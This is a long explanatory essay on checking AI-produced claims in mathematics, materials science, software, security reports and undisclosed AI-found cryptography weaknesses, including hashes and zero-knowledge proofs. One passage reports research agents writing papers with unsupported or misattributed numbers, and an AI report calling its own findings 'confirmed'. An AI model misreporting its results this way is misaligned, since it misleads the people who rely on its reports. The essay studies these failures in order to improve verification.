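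In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes the resulting difficulty. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, had used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve an open problem that the computer scientist had posed in 2015. The model took nearly an hour to produce a proof of more than seven pages. The proof seemed well written, but the computer scientist, who works in that area, could not find the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in mind. The two asked the model to look for faults, partly by testing many examples, and it found none.

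In the end the blogger found it easier to prove the result from scratch. The new proof is two pages long and proves a slightly stronger result. It confirms that the theorem is true but leaves open whether the model's seven-page proof is correct. The work also took a lot of time from one of the few people able to do it, and the blogger doubts that there are enough such people to do the same for large numbers of AI-written proofs.

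Some of the most practical advice comes from a website that tracks the hundreds of problems Erdős posed. People began sending it AI-generated solutions months before most mathematicians had to deal with them, and its contributors wrote guidance on when to trust one. In February 2026 Tao recommended this guidance to people expecting AI-written answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems. He highlighted the advice to formalise the argument in Lean, but warned that a Lean proof may be worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. He listed dangers including extra axioms and a subtly wrong formal statement. The second danger is greatest when an AI system also wrote the statement.

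Riehl would go further and not count AI-generated text as a proof until someone has formally verified it. She acknowledges that this is a higher standard than mathematicians apply to one another. Timothy Chow objected in the same discussion that people and software have produced proofs together for decades, with no clear line between the two. He also expected a strict rule to encourage lying, because admitting to using AI could mean months of work in Lean. Another participant had already met a recent mathematics PhD who hid that a key idea for his thesis had come from a language model.

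Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual ways. This seems the most realistic option for papers like OpenAI's. Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors, which are easy to miss in a long calculation. People would still have to check the assumptions that a partial formalisation starts from, but they would have much less to read.

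### AI models as critics

AI models can also help people read proofs. Readers who used them on Masullo's 940-page draft reported problems in it within about eight hours. According to Torres, Vakil posted the draft on 20 November 2026, a year earlier than planned and on the same day that Alpöge released his Lean proof of the same hypothesis.

Models can check proofs impressively fast, but they sometimes flag gaps that do not exist, so a specialist still has to examine each one. A specific objection from a model is more useful than a verdict that the proof is correct. The blogger with the seven-page proof received such a verdict and still had to prove the theorem again.

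Mathematicians could measure how often AI critics miss a fatal flaw by planting errors in proofs, as the BMJ's editors did in medical papers.

Any faults in Masullo's draft do not affect the truth of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof has already established. The draft would still have been valuable if it had held up, because people could have learned from it why the hypothesis is true.

### Is a correct proof enough?

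Torres recounts that on the same day, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. The most digested was a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. Next came a readable but still incomplete proof of a similar breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Alpöge's proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Although people understood it least, mathematicians had the best grounds for believing it, because several kernels had accepted it by the next day.

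Some mathematicians are comfortable with that. Buzzard told Live Science that nobody fully understands some papers with 20 authors, because each author knows only one part, and that this is fine. He also pointed to the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer check thousands of cases. Many of their colleagues were upset, but acceptance grew over decades, helped by a simpler computer proof in 1997 and a formally verified one in 2005, and the theorem is now in textbooks. Chow said in the Zulip discussion that if people have properly vetted an argument, its origin doesn't matter.

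Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that they are true until he has studied them himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture one that crosses it three times, and by failing they come to see why the claim is true. When Lean checks a proof for them, people skip this process and learn that the proof is correct without seeing why the result is true.

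Tao described a related loss in the Zulip discussion. Human authors convey insight through notation and the order of an argument, and he wrote that this insight comes partly from trying different strategies and learning from failed attempts. When he worked with AlphaEvolve, he found the records of its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results, and he suggested that researchers share their prompts and conversations with AI models. Leech and colleagues note that in October OpenAI provided the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Chow cautioned that publishing every failed attempt would make proofs harder to read, which is a good reason to keep such records separate from the paper.

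Friedman's standard is too strict as a test of what mathematicians may build on. They already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a theorem that several kernels have accepted is safer to build on than most of those. But he is right that a certificate leaves out much of what people want from a proof. His objection to calling results "solved" on the day of their release is also fair, especially for the October papers without Lean code. The argument that certified correctness is enough doesn't apply to those papers, because nothing has certified them. Until someone formalises them, the only real check on their correctness is a reader who understands the argument.

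Some mathematicians have started to treat understanding as a task in itself. Students at Caltech had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, but several thousand people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared it would produce many worthless papers. After Tao and Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the two sides together, the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. Quanta Magazine reports that one of the existing proofs on their list is more than 250 pages long and fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal. The new plan gave teams 40 hours to work on the problems, and gave some teams two more months to revise and write up what they found.

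## How are AI claims about experiments and software checked?

A mathematician can check a proof from its text or Lean files, but to check a claim that a crystal exists or that a drug reduces scarring, someone has to make the crystal or give the drug to living cells. However fast an AI system can reason, the chemistry or biology still takes time. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, describe making predicted compounds in a furnace. Melting the ingredients took a few minutes, but some samples then spent a week at 1,000 °C.

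Software is quicker to test, since a computer can run it at once, but tests cover only the inputs tried. Suppose an AI system writes a program that identifies every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The program passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025 but wrongly identifies 2100 as a leap year. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-digit binary numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

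### GNoME and the A-Lab

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on AI and new materials. The first, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), reported that GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system, had found 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with those in existing databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another.

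A compound counts as stable here if calculations indicate that its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds on the list. Its status therefore depends on which other compounds are listed, and adding GNoME's compounds removed at least 5,000 earlier materials from the list. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, so some of its predictions were right. Those 736 are only about 0.2% of the 381,000, but that percentage isn't a success rate, because chemists had presumably never tried to make most of the others.

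The second paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software interprets the pattern and plans the next attempt. The paper reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

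Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the published X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

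- In 24 cases, the product was probably a known compound in which some elements share positions at random.
- In 18 cases, the claimed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly.
- In eight cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In three cases, the compound was already in the standard database.

The most common error arose because the databases contain only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own fixed positions, but similar elements often mix in a furnace. For Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted arrangement of magnesium and nickel should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak and matches a mixed magnesium–nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were very likely relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians.

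Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had answered an early version of this criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he presented more data to support the claims and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

More than two years after publishing their paper, Szymanski and colleagues conceded in an *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that had been in the training data and four whose X-ray patterns were inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which Leeman and colleagues would not. By that looser standard the robots made most of their targets, but the claim of 41 discoveries does not hold.

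GNoME's list had similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten of the 384,870 entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. Ten is a small sample, but they also counted 18,138 entries in the full list containing radioactive elements, such as actinium, that don't occur in nature in usable amounts.

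At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying to make all 381,000 of GNoME's stable structures would take about 310 years, so researchers have used other models to estimate how many could be made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) started from a larger set of 554,054 GNoME structures that were stable or very nearly so, and its models rated 92,310 as likely to be possible to make. This is still a prediction, and the models cannot handle crystals in which elements share positions.

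Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three other databases. At least one database listed each compound as stable or nearly so. Eight formed as ordered crystals of the intended composition, although two had a different structure from the predicted one. A more thorough literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight. By the strictest standard, which counts only new compounds with the predicted structure, three of the 34 predictions succeeded. Other groups' results range from none of 15 to 15 of 16, and the group with 15 successes worked within one well-understood chemical family.

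Checks that take less work could have ruled out many of the failures. Eleven of the 34 targets, including all eight successes, had a low predicted risk of disorder, were listed as stable in one particular database, and passed a calculation of whether the crystal would hold together as its atoms vibrate. Di Gianluca and colleagues derived this filter from the same 34 results, so it needs testing on new targets. Comparing databases also helps. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another, so at least one database was wrong about each.

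### Research reports written by AI

By 2025 AI systems were writing whole research reports. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked outside scientists to check them. The scientists, who did not see Kosmos's code or citations, marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

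| Kind of statement | Share supported | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Only 19 interpretations were checked, so the true share that are supported could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. But this weakest category is also the most important, because interpretations usually contain the discovery. The overall figure is not comparable with the 55% of published claims that held up in SCORE, because SCORE's teams repeated whole studies, while a scientist could support a Kosmos statement by reanalysing the same data or finding a paper.

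Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently audited three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing each with chance. The first was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly certain other genes respond to radiation. Only four cell lines had complete data, and about 76% of random sets of five genes showed a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat rejected this hypothesis and judged another, a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer, uncertain.

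The remaining hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as predictors of the radiation response in breast cancer cells. OGT did no better than chance, but only 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1's correlation across 16 cell lines. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a success, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. New cell lines would be a much better test, because 0.39% of 10,000 genes is still 39 genes, and a system that searches thousands of genes for a strong correlation is likely to find some by chance.

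More recent agents also misreport their work. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents, including one based on Claude Fable 5, each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run.

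Misattributed numbers are hard to catch. A simple search of the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the context, and people agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also traceable. The 21 passes are uncertain too, because a different AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

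Outside checkers can do little to verify claims about experiments and software when a laboratory publishes only the finished paper and not the agent's files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on finding hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With the code and other records of the work, they were right 81.5% of the time.

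### An AI-proposed treatment in the laboratory

Reanalysing old data cannot show whether a treatment works. Google's AI co-scientist is a system that proposes hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked it for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. He told PsyPost that his team gave it one carefully prepared prompt and received one response (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*).

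Peltz's team tested the suggested drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three drugs the system recommended significantly reduced fibrosis. Peltz's initial choices did not work, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vorinostat Blocks 91% of Damage Response Driving Liver Scarring*. The 91% in that headline is how much vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, reduced the changes that a scarring signal causes in how cells package their DNA, not how much it reduced scarring itself.

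This test is stronger evidence than an audit of a report, because the drugs could have failed. It isn't fully independent, since Peltz is a co-author of the Nature paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory with no tie to Google could repeat the test. Even then, organoids can't show whether a drug would help patients. The Nature paper alone took almost 14 months from submission to acceptance.

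### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) evaluated an AI agent on a small set of real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix a real problem in a program and automated tests judge the result. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which METR measured by having them also review human-written changes.

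Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that had passed the SWE-bench tests included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Poor-quality code can still be correct, but the other two reasons mean the tests had missed real faults.

METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on AI. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The study is therefore better evidence about what the tests miss than about how well current agents write code.

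Manual review is also becoming a bottleneck. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review took 441.5% longer, so a one-hour review would take nearly five and a half hours. These figures come from a vendor, and other changes in the teams may explain part of the increase.

### Security reports

A reported security flaw is easier to check when the report includes a working demonstration, such as a file that makes a program crash. Maintainers can run the file in an isolated environment and see the crash, although they still have to judge whether an attacker could exploit it. A report without a demonstration can take far longer to check, because a maintainer may have to show that the described attack is impossible under any conditions before rejecting it.

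The project that maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, has received many AI-written security reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project had paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 genuine security problems since 2019. In 2025 it received about two security reports a week. Stenberg called about 20% of them "AI slop", and by early July only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine. At that rate, maintainers would read about 20 reports over ten weeks to find one real flaw.

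Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Banning them didn't work because they could open new accounts. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

The reports then became much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises a later post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share at about 15–16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send in guesses, but AI models were also improving, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed. The maintainers' workload did not shrink, because the number of reports had doubled again and more of them described flaws that needed fixing.

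In one batch of 45 AI findings, curl's maintainers judged that 41 (91%) identified real defects. They confirmed five of these (11% of the batch) as security flaws and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the remaining findings were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, since following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

An AI system's own verdict cannot replace outside checks. A report from an Anthropic model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg found the word "a little amusing" because only the AI had confirmed them at that point (quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

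### Cost, delay and false claims

| Claim | What a check costs | How long it takes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted material | A furnace, X-ray equipment and a specialist | Up to a week or more per sample | 26 of 34 did not form (Di Gianluca and colleagues) |
| Statement in a research report | A specialist's time, and ideally the agent's files | As long as the reanalysis, or much longer if it needs a new experiment | 21 of 102 (Mitchener and colleagues) |
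| Code that passed its tests | A maintainer's time | As long as a careful reading | About half (METR) |
| Security report | Little with a demonstration, much more without one | Often minutes with a demonstration | About 84–85% in early 2026 (daily.dev) |

These failure rates do not show which field's AI systems are the most reliable. Kosmos's developers chose the reports for their test, whereas anyone can send a report to curl. The standards also differ. A maintainer may reject code that works, and a report that fails to identify a security flaw may still describe an ordinary bug.

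Automation makes some experiments cheaper. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reports that the A-Lab cost $2 million and can process up to 200 samples a day. But the experiments caused little of the delay in settling the A-Lab's claims. The robots finished in 17 days, outside chemists published their re-examination 14 weeks after the original paper, and the correction took more than two years. A search for similar known crystals would have raised the main doubt before publication. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took only a few seconds to find close matches for all 43 of the A-Lab's reported products, including the partial successes.

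## How can a claim be checked when the evidence is withheld?

An outsider can repeat an experiment or rerun a program only if the claimant shares enough of it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

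For centuries, scientists have claimed discoveries while keeping the details secret. Mathematicians have since found better ways to support such claims, but each requires the claimant to publish something.

### What outsiders could infer in December

The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical, so fixing one program would not remove them. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), supported part of this account. He told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*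 (2026).

Both companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Replacing the cryptography in a large company takes a lot of work, so this is better evidence than words alone. But it is only a plan, and the prospect of quantum computers already gave them a reason to switch. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, backed a faster transition, but it is unclear how many of them had seen the evidence.

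Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published unrelated papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Anyone could read these papers, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that within a week outside cryptographers had judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) also assessed the results Anthropic had reported and said it remained confident in its standards. Soghoian notes that NIST seems to have meant the published papers, so its confidence is not a check on the secret findings.

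Johnson noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) that nobody had said which standards those findings affected, or whether they only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind the standards or broke them completely.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, tried to work out where the weakness was from advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. The NSA told operators of sensitive systems to look for several methods, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That includes P-256, which is used across much of the internet. The NSA did not flag RSA and allowed it as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His inference was reasonable but not conclusive,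 because the NSA's approved lists had already left out P-256. The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*).

Even if that is right, we still don't know how serious the weakness is. The owner of an elliptic-curve key picks a secret number, the private key, and calculates a public key from it. Recovering the private key from a P-256 public key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published method. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone reduced this to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Soghoian relays a report by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source that P-256 was "broken" and cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from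 most people. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. These accounts are compatible, but both come from people the public can't question.

The word "separately" in the joint statement is also hard to interpret. According to Tangermann's account of the New York Times report, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. A rival's replication is a valuable check that the result is correct. But if OpenAI knew there was something to find, its success is weaker evidence of how easily another laboratory could find the weakness unaided.

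### Anagrams and hashes

In 1610 Galileo made a discovery about Saturn with his telescope. He wanted credit for it before he was ready to announce it, so he circulated it as 37 jumbled letters. Months later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force".

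Each anagram was a commitment, a published code that fixes a secret so that people can check the secret against it later. Galileo's was a poor one, because the same letters could spell more than one claim. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 letters into a Latin greeting to two moons of Mars, which do exist but were not seen until 1877. Galileo's intended claim, that Saturn is triple, was wrong, and he had actually seen its rings.

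Modern commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. To commit to a finding, a researcher writes it in a file, adds a long random string and publishes the file's hash somewhere they cannot alter it later. When the researcher releases the file, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

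The random string stops outsiders from guessing the hidden text. Without it, an outsider could hash "P-256 is weak" and thousands of similar sentences until one matched. A dishonest researcher might try to prepare two files with the same hash and later release whichever was more convenient. With SHA-256, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by any known method.

Anthropic published commitments of this kind in April 2026, when it described the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Many of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the company published hashes of some of the reports and exploits. It promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

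A matching hash shows that the claimant had the file by the date the hash was published. It does not show how much earlier the claimant had it, whether an AI system wrote it or whether its contents are true. It also gives no information about other files. A claimant could publish one hash for a file stating "RSA is weak" and another for "elliptic curves are weak", then reveal only the file that turned out to be right. Readers can guard against this by treating a claim as failed if the claimant has not revealed the file behind its hash by a stated deadline.

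### A zero-knowledge proof with a map

A hash gives readers no evidence that a finding is correct until the claimant reveals what was hashed, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker immediately without revealing why the claim is true. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their statement, helped invent these proofs in the 1980s.

Suppose a prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. The prover wants to convince a checker of this but keep the colouring secret. They repeat the following round many times:

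1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that every red region might become blue, for example. The prover then sends the checker a separate commitment to the colour of each region.
2. The checker picks one border at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions on either side of that border, and the checker confirms that their colours differ.

If the prover is lying, at least one border must separate two regions of the same colour. On a map with 20 borders, the checker has at least a one in 20 chance of picking such a border, so a lying prover has at most a 95% chance of passing each round. The chance of passing every round is at most 0.6% over 100 rounds and about one in five million over 300.

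The checker learns nothing about the colouring itself. In each round of an honest proof, the checker sees two different colours, equally likely to be any two of the three. The checker could have produced the same kind of record alone by picking two different colours at random each round. Comparing rounds doesn't help, because the prover reshuffles the colours every time.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used this protocol to show that every NP claim has a zero-knowledge proof if secure commitments exist. A prover can translate any short certificate into such a map colouring, although practical systems use more efficient methods. The prover can also use a hash of the commitments to choose the questions, which removes the need for a live checker and lets anyone check the proof later.

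### Google's secret quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to support a security claim. Shor's algorithm can recover elliptic-curve private keys on a large enough quantum computer, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, would be enough to break a 256-bit curve in minutes. No such machine exists yet. Google kept the details secret to prevent misuse, according to Bischoff in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

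The secret was two quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. Google's researchers wrote an ordinary program to test a circuit for adding two points on the curve, a step the attack repeats many times. The program simulated the circuit on thousands of inputs derived from the circuit's own hash, so the prover could not freely choose easy ones. It also counted the qubits and operations. The zero-knowledge proof showed that the program had accepted a circuit within the stated limits. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits depended on further assumptions about future hardware, which the proof did not cover.

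Bischoff writes that the secrecy backfired. In April, the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's test program and exploited them to produce an apparently valid proof that it had a circuit that beat Google's, when it had no such circuit. Google corrected the program, and the forgery did not show that Google's claim was false. The mathematics of the proof system had worked as intended, but it could establish only that the test program accepted something. As with a formal statement in Lean, people still had to check that the program tested what Google said it did.

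A zero-knowledge proof can hide the evidence for a claim, but the claim itself must be public. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could use one to support the statement "we can break the elliptic curve P-256 in 2¹⁰⁰ steps", but they would have to name the algorithm, which they have declined to do. Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs also rely on elliptic curves, so anyone checking this particular claim should ask for one that doesn't.

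If running an attack takes little enough computation, outsiders don't need such a proof. They can create a new public key and ask the claimant for the matching private key. The answer would be as easy to check as the factors of RSA-260 and would not reveal the method.

A smaller advance is harder to demonstrate. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green compared them in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so people can run the code and see that it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtle speed-up, which is much harder to confirm. Green writes that a Lean proof can help, although experts often have to check its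 formal statement.

In principle, a laboratory could keep such a Lean proof secret and show in zero knowledge that a kernel accepts it. But this would work only for attacks with a provable speed, and cryptographers often estimate speed from unproven assumptions.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge methods can also support a claim about which model produced an answer. Users usually can't tell whether an answer came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a middleman substituted. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system meant to solve this. The provider first commits to a model, which fixes the numbers that make it up without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

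The main obstacle is the computation needed to prove a run. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving one of the roughly three-hour runs behind OpenAI's October results would take nine to twelve days on the same hardware.

A proof of this kind could have shown that Claude wrote the code of the Riemann proof, but not who supplied the decisive idea, unless Alpöge also published his prompts. A claimant can also choose which runs to prove and leave out many failed ones. Work that happens outside the model, such as web searches or running other programs, needs separate evidence.

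A company also has to commit to a model early, by publishing its hash when it releases the model. Outsiders can then confirm later that the same model produced a result. If the hash first appears with the result, they can confirm only that some model produced it, which may not be the released one.

### Relying on someone who has seen the evidence

In December, the public depended mostly on trusted intermediaries, people or bodies that see the evidence and report a verdict. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices declared, "in consultation with these technology companies", that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse's confirmation followed a day later, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin's report does not explain how the NCSC verified it. The official verdicts may all be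 correct, but they are not independent of one another.

The NSA is probably the most competent checker available. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. But the agency also breaks codes, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers mistrust the NSA and asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses.

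Past cases give reasons for both confidence and suspicion. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA kept secret the reasoning behind certain tables in DES, a US encryption standard, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had deepened the suspicion. Outsiders could investigate both cases because the algorithms were public, but in December 2026 they had nothing comparable to examine.

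Outside experts can't easily correct an intermediary, either. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Academic cryptographers' silence is therefore not evidence that they agree with the government. He would rather the government brief cryptographers and let them talk, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

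The NSA may also gain more control over who can check the claims. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and wants security clearances and a "first look" at the findings of any future work. VandeHei gives a milder account, in which the administration asked the companies to pause and it is unclear whether all of them did. If only people with the NSA's permission may repeat the work, nobody else will be able to test the agency's verdict.

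An intermediary could make its verdict more useful by publishing how it checked the claim and what it was not allowed to see. Evaluators working inside laboratories face a similar problem when a company can redact their reports.

### Public safety and commercial advantage

The case for hiding the method is strong because organisations need years to replace an encryption scheme, whereas maintainers can often fix a software flaw within months. Under the NCSC's timetable, organisations have until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems. Attackers can also store encrypted data now and read it later, so a faster switch won't protect messages they have already collected.

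The case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Defenders need to know what to replace first, and Soghoian warns that panic could lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. But naming the algorithms would help attackers know where to look. That hint may be more useful than it used to be, because an attacker with a capable AI model might need little else. If OpenAI did replicate a finding Anthropic had made only weeks or months earlier, that is some evidence for this concern.

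Secrecy can also serve a company's commercial interests. A laboratory that says its unreleased model has alarmed the NSA gains a reputation for having powerful technology, and no competitor can show that it is exaggerating. Details of the prompts and computing power behind a discovery could help both attackers and competitors, so outsiders can't tell which group a company withheld them to guard against.

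Anthropic's record is consistent with a concern for safety. It published the HAWK and AES attacks in July, when neither affected any system in use, and it has withheld findings that do affect such systems. But safety seems a weaker reason for the companies to hide the dates of their discoveries. The dates would be of little use to an attacker, and they would help outsiders judge how independent the two discoveries were. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, so withholding the dates may not have been entirely their decision.

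The joint statement contains no hashes of the findings, although properly made hashes would not have revealed the algorithm or the method. It also sets no date for publishing the evidence.

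## What does a correct result or a high score show about a system's capability?

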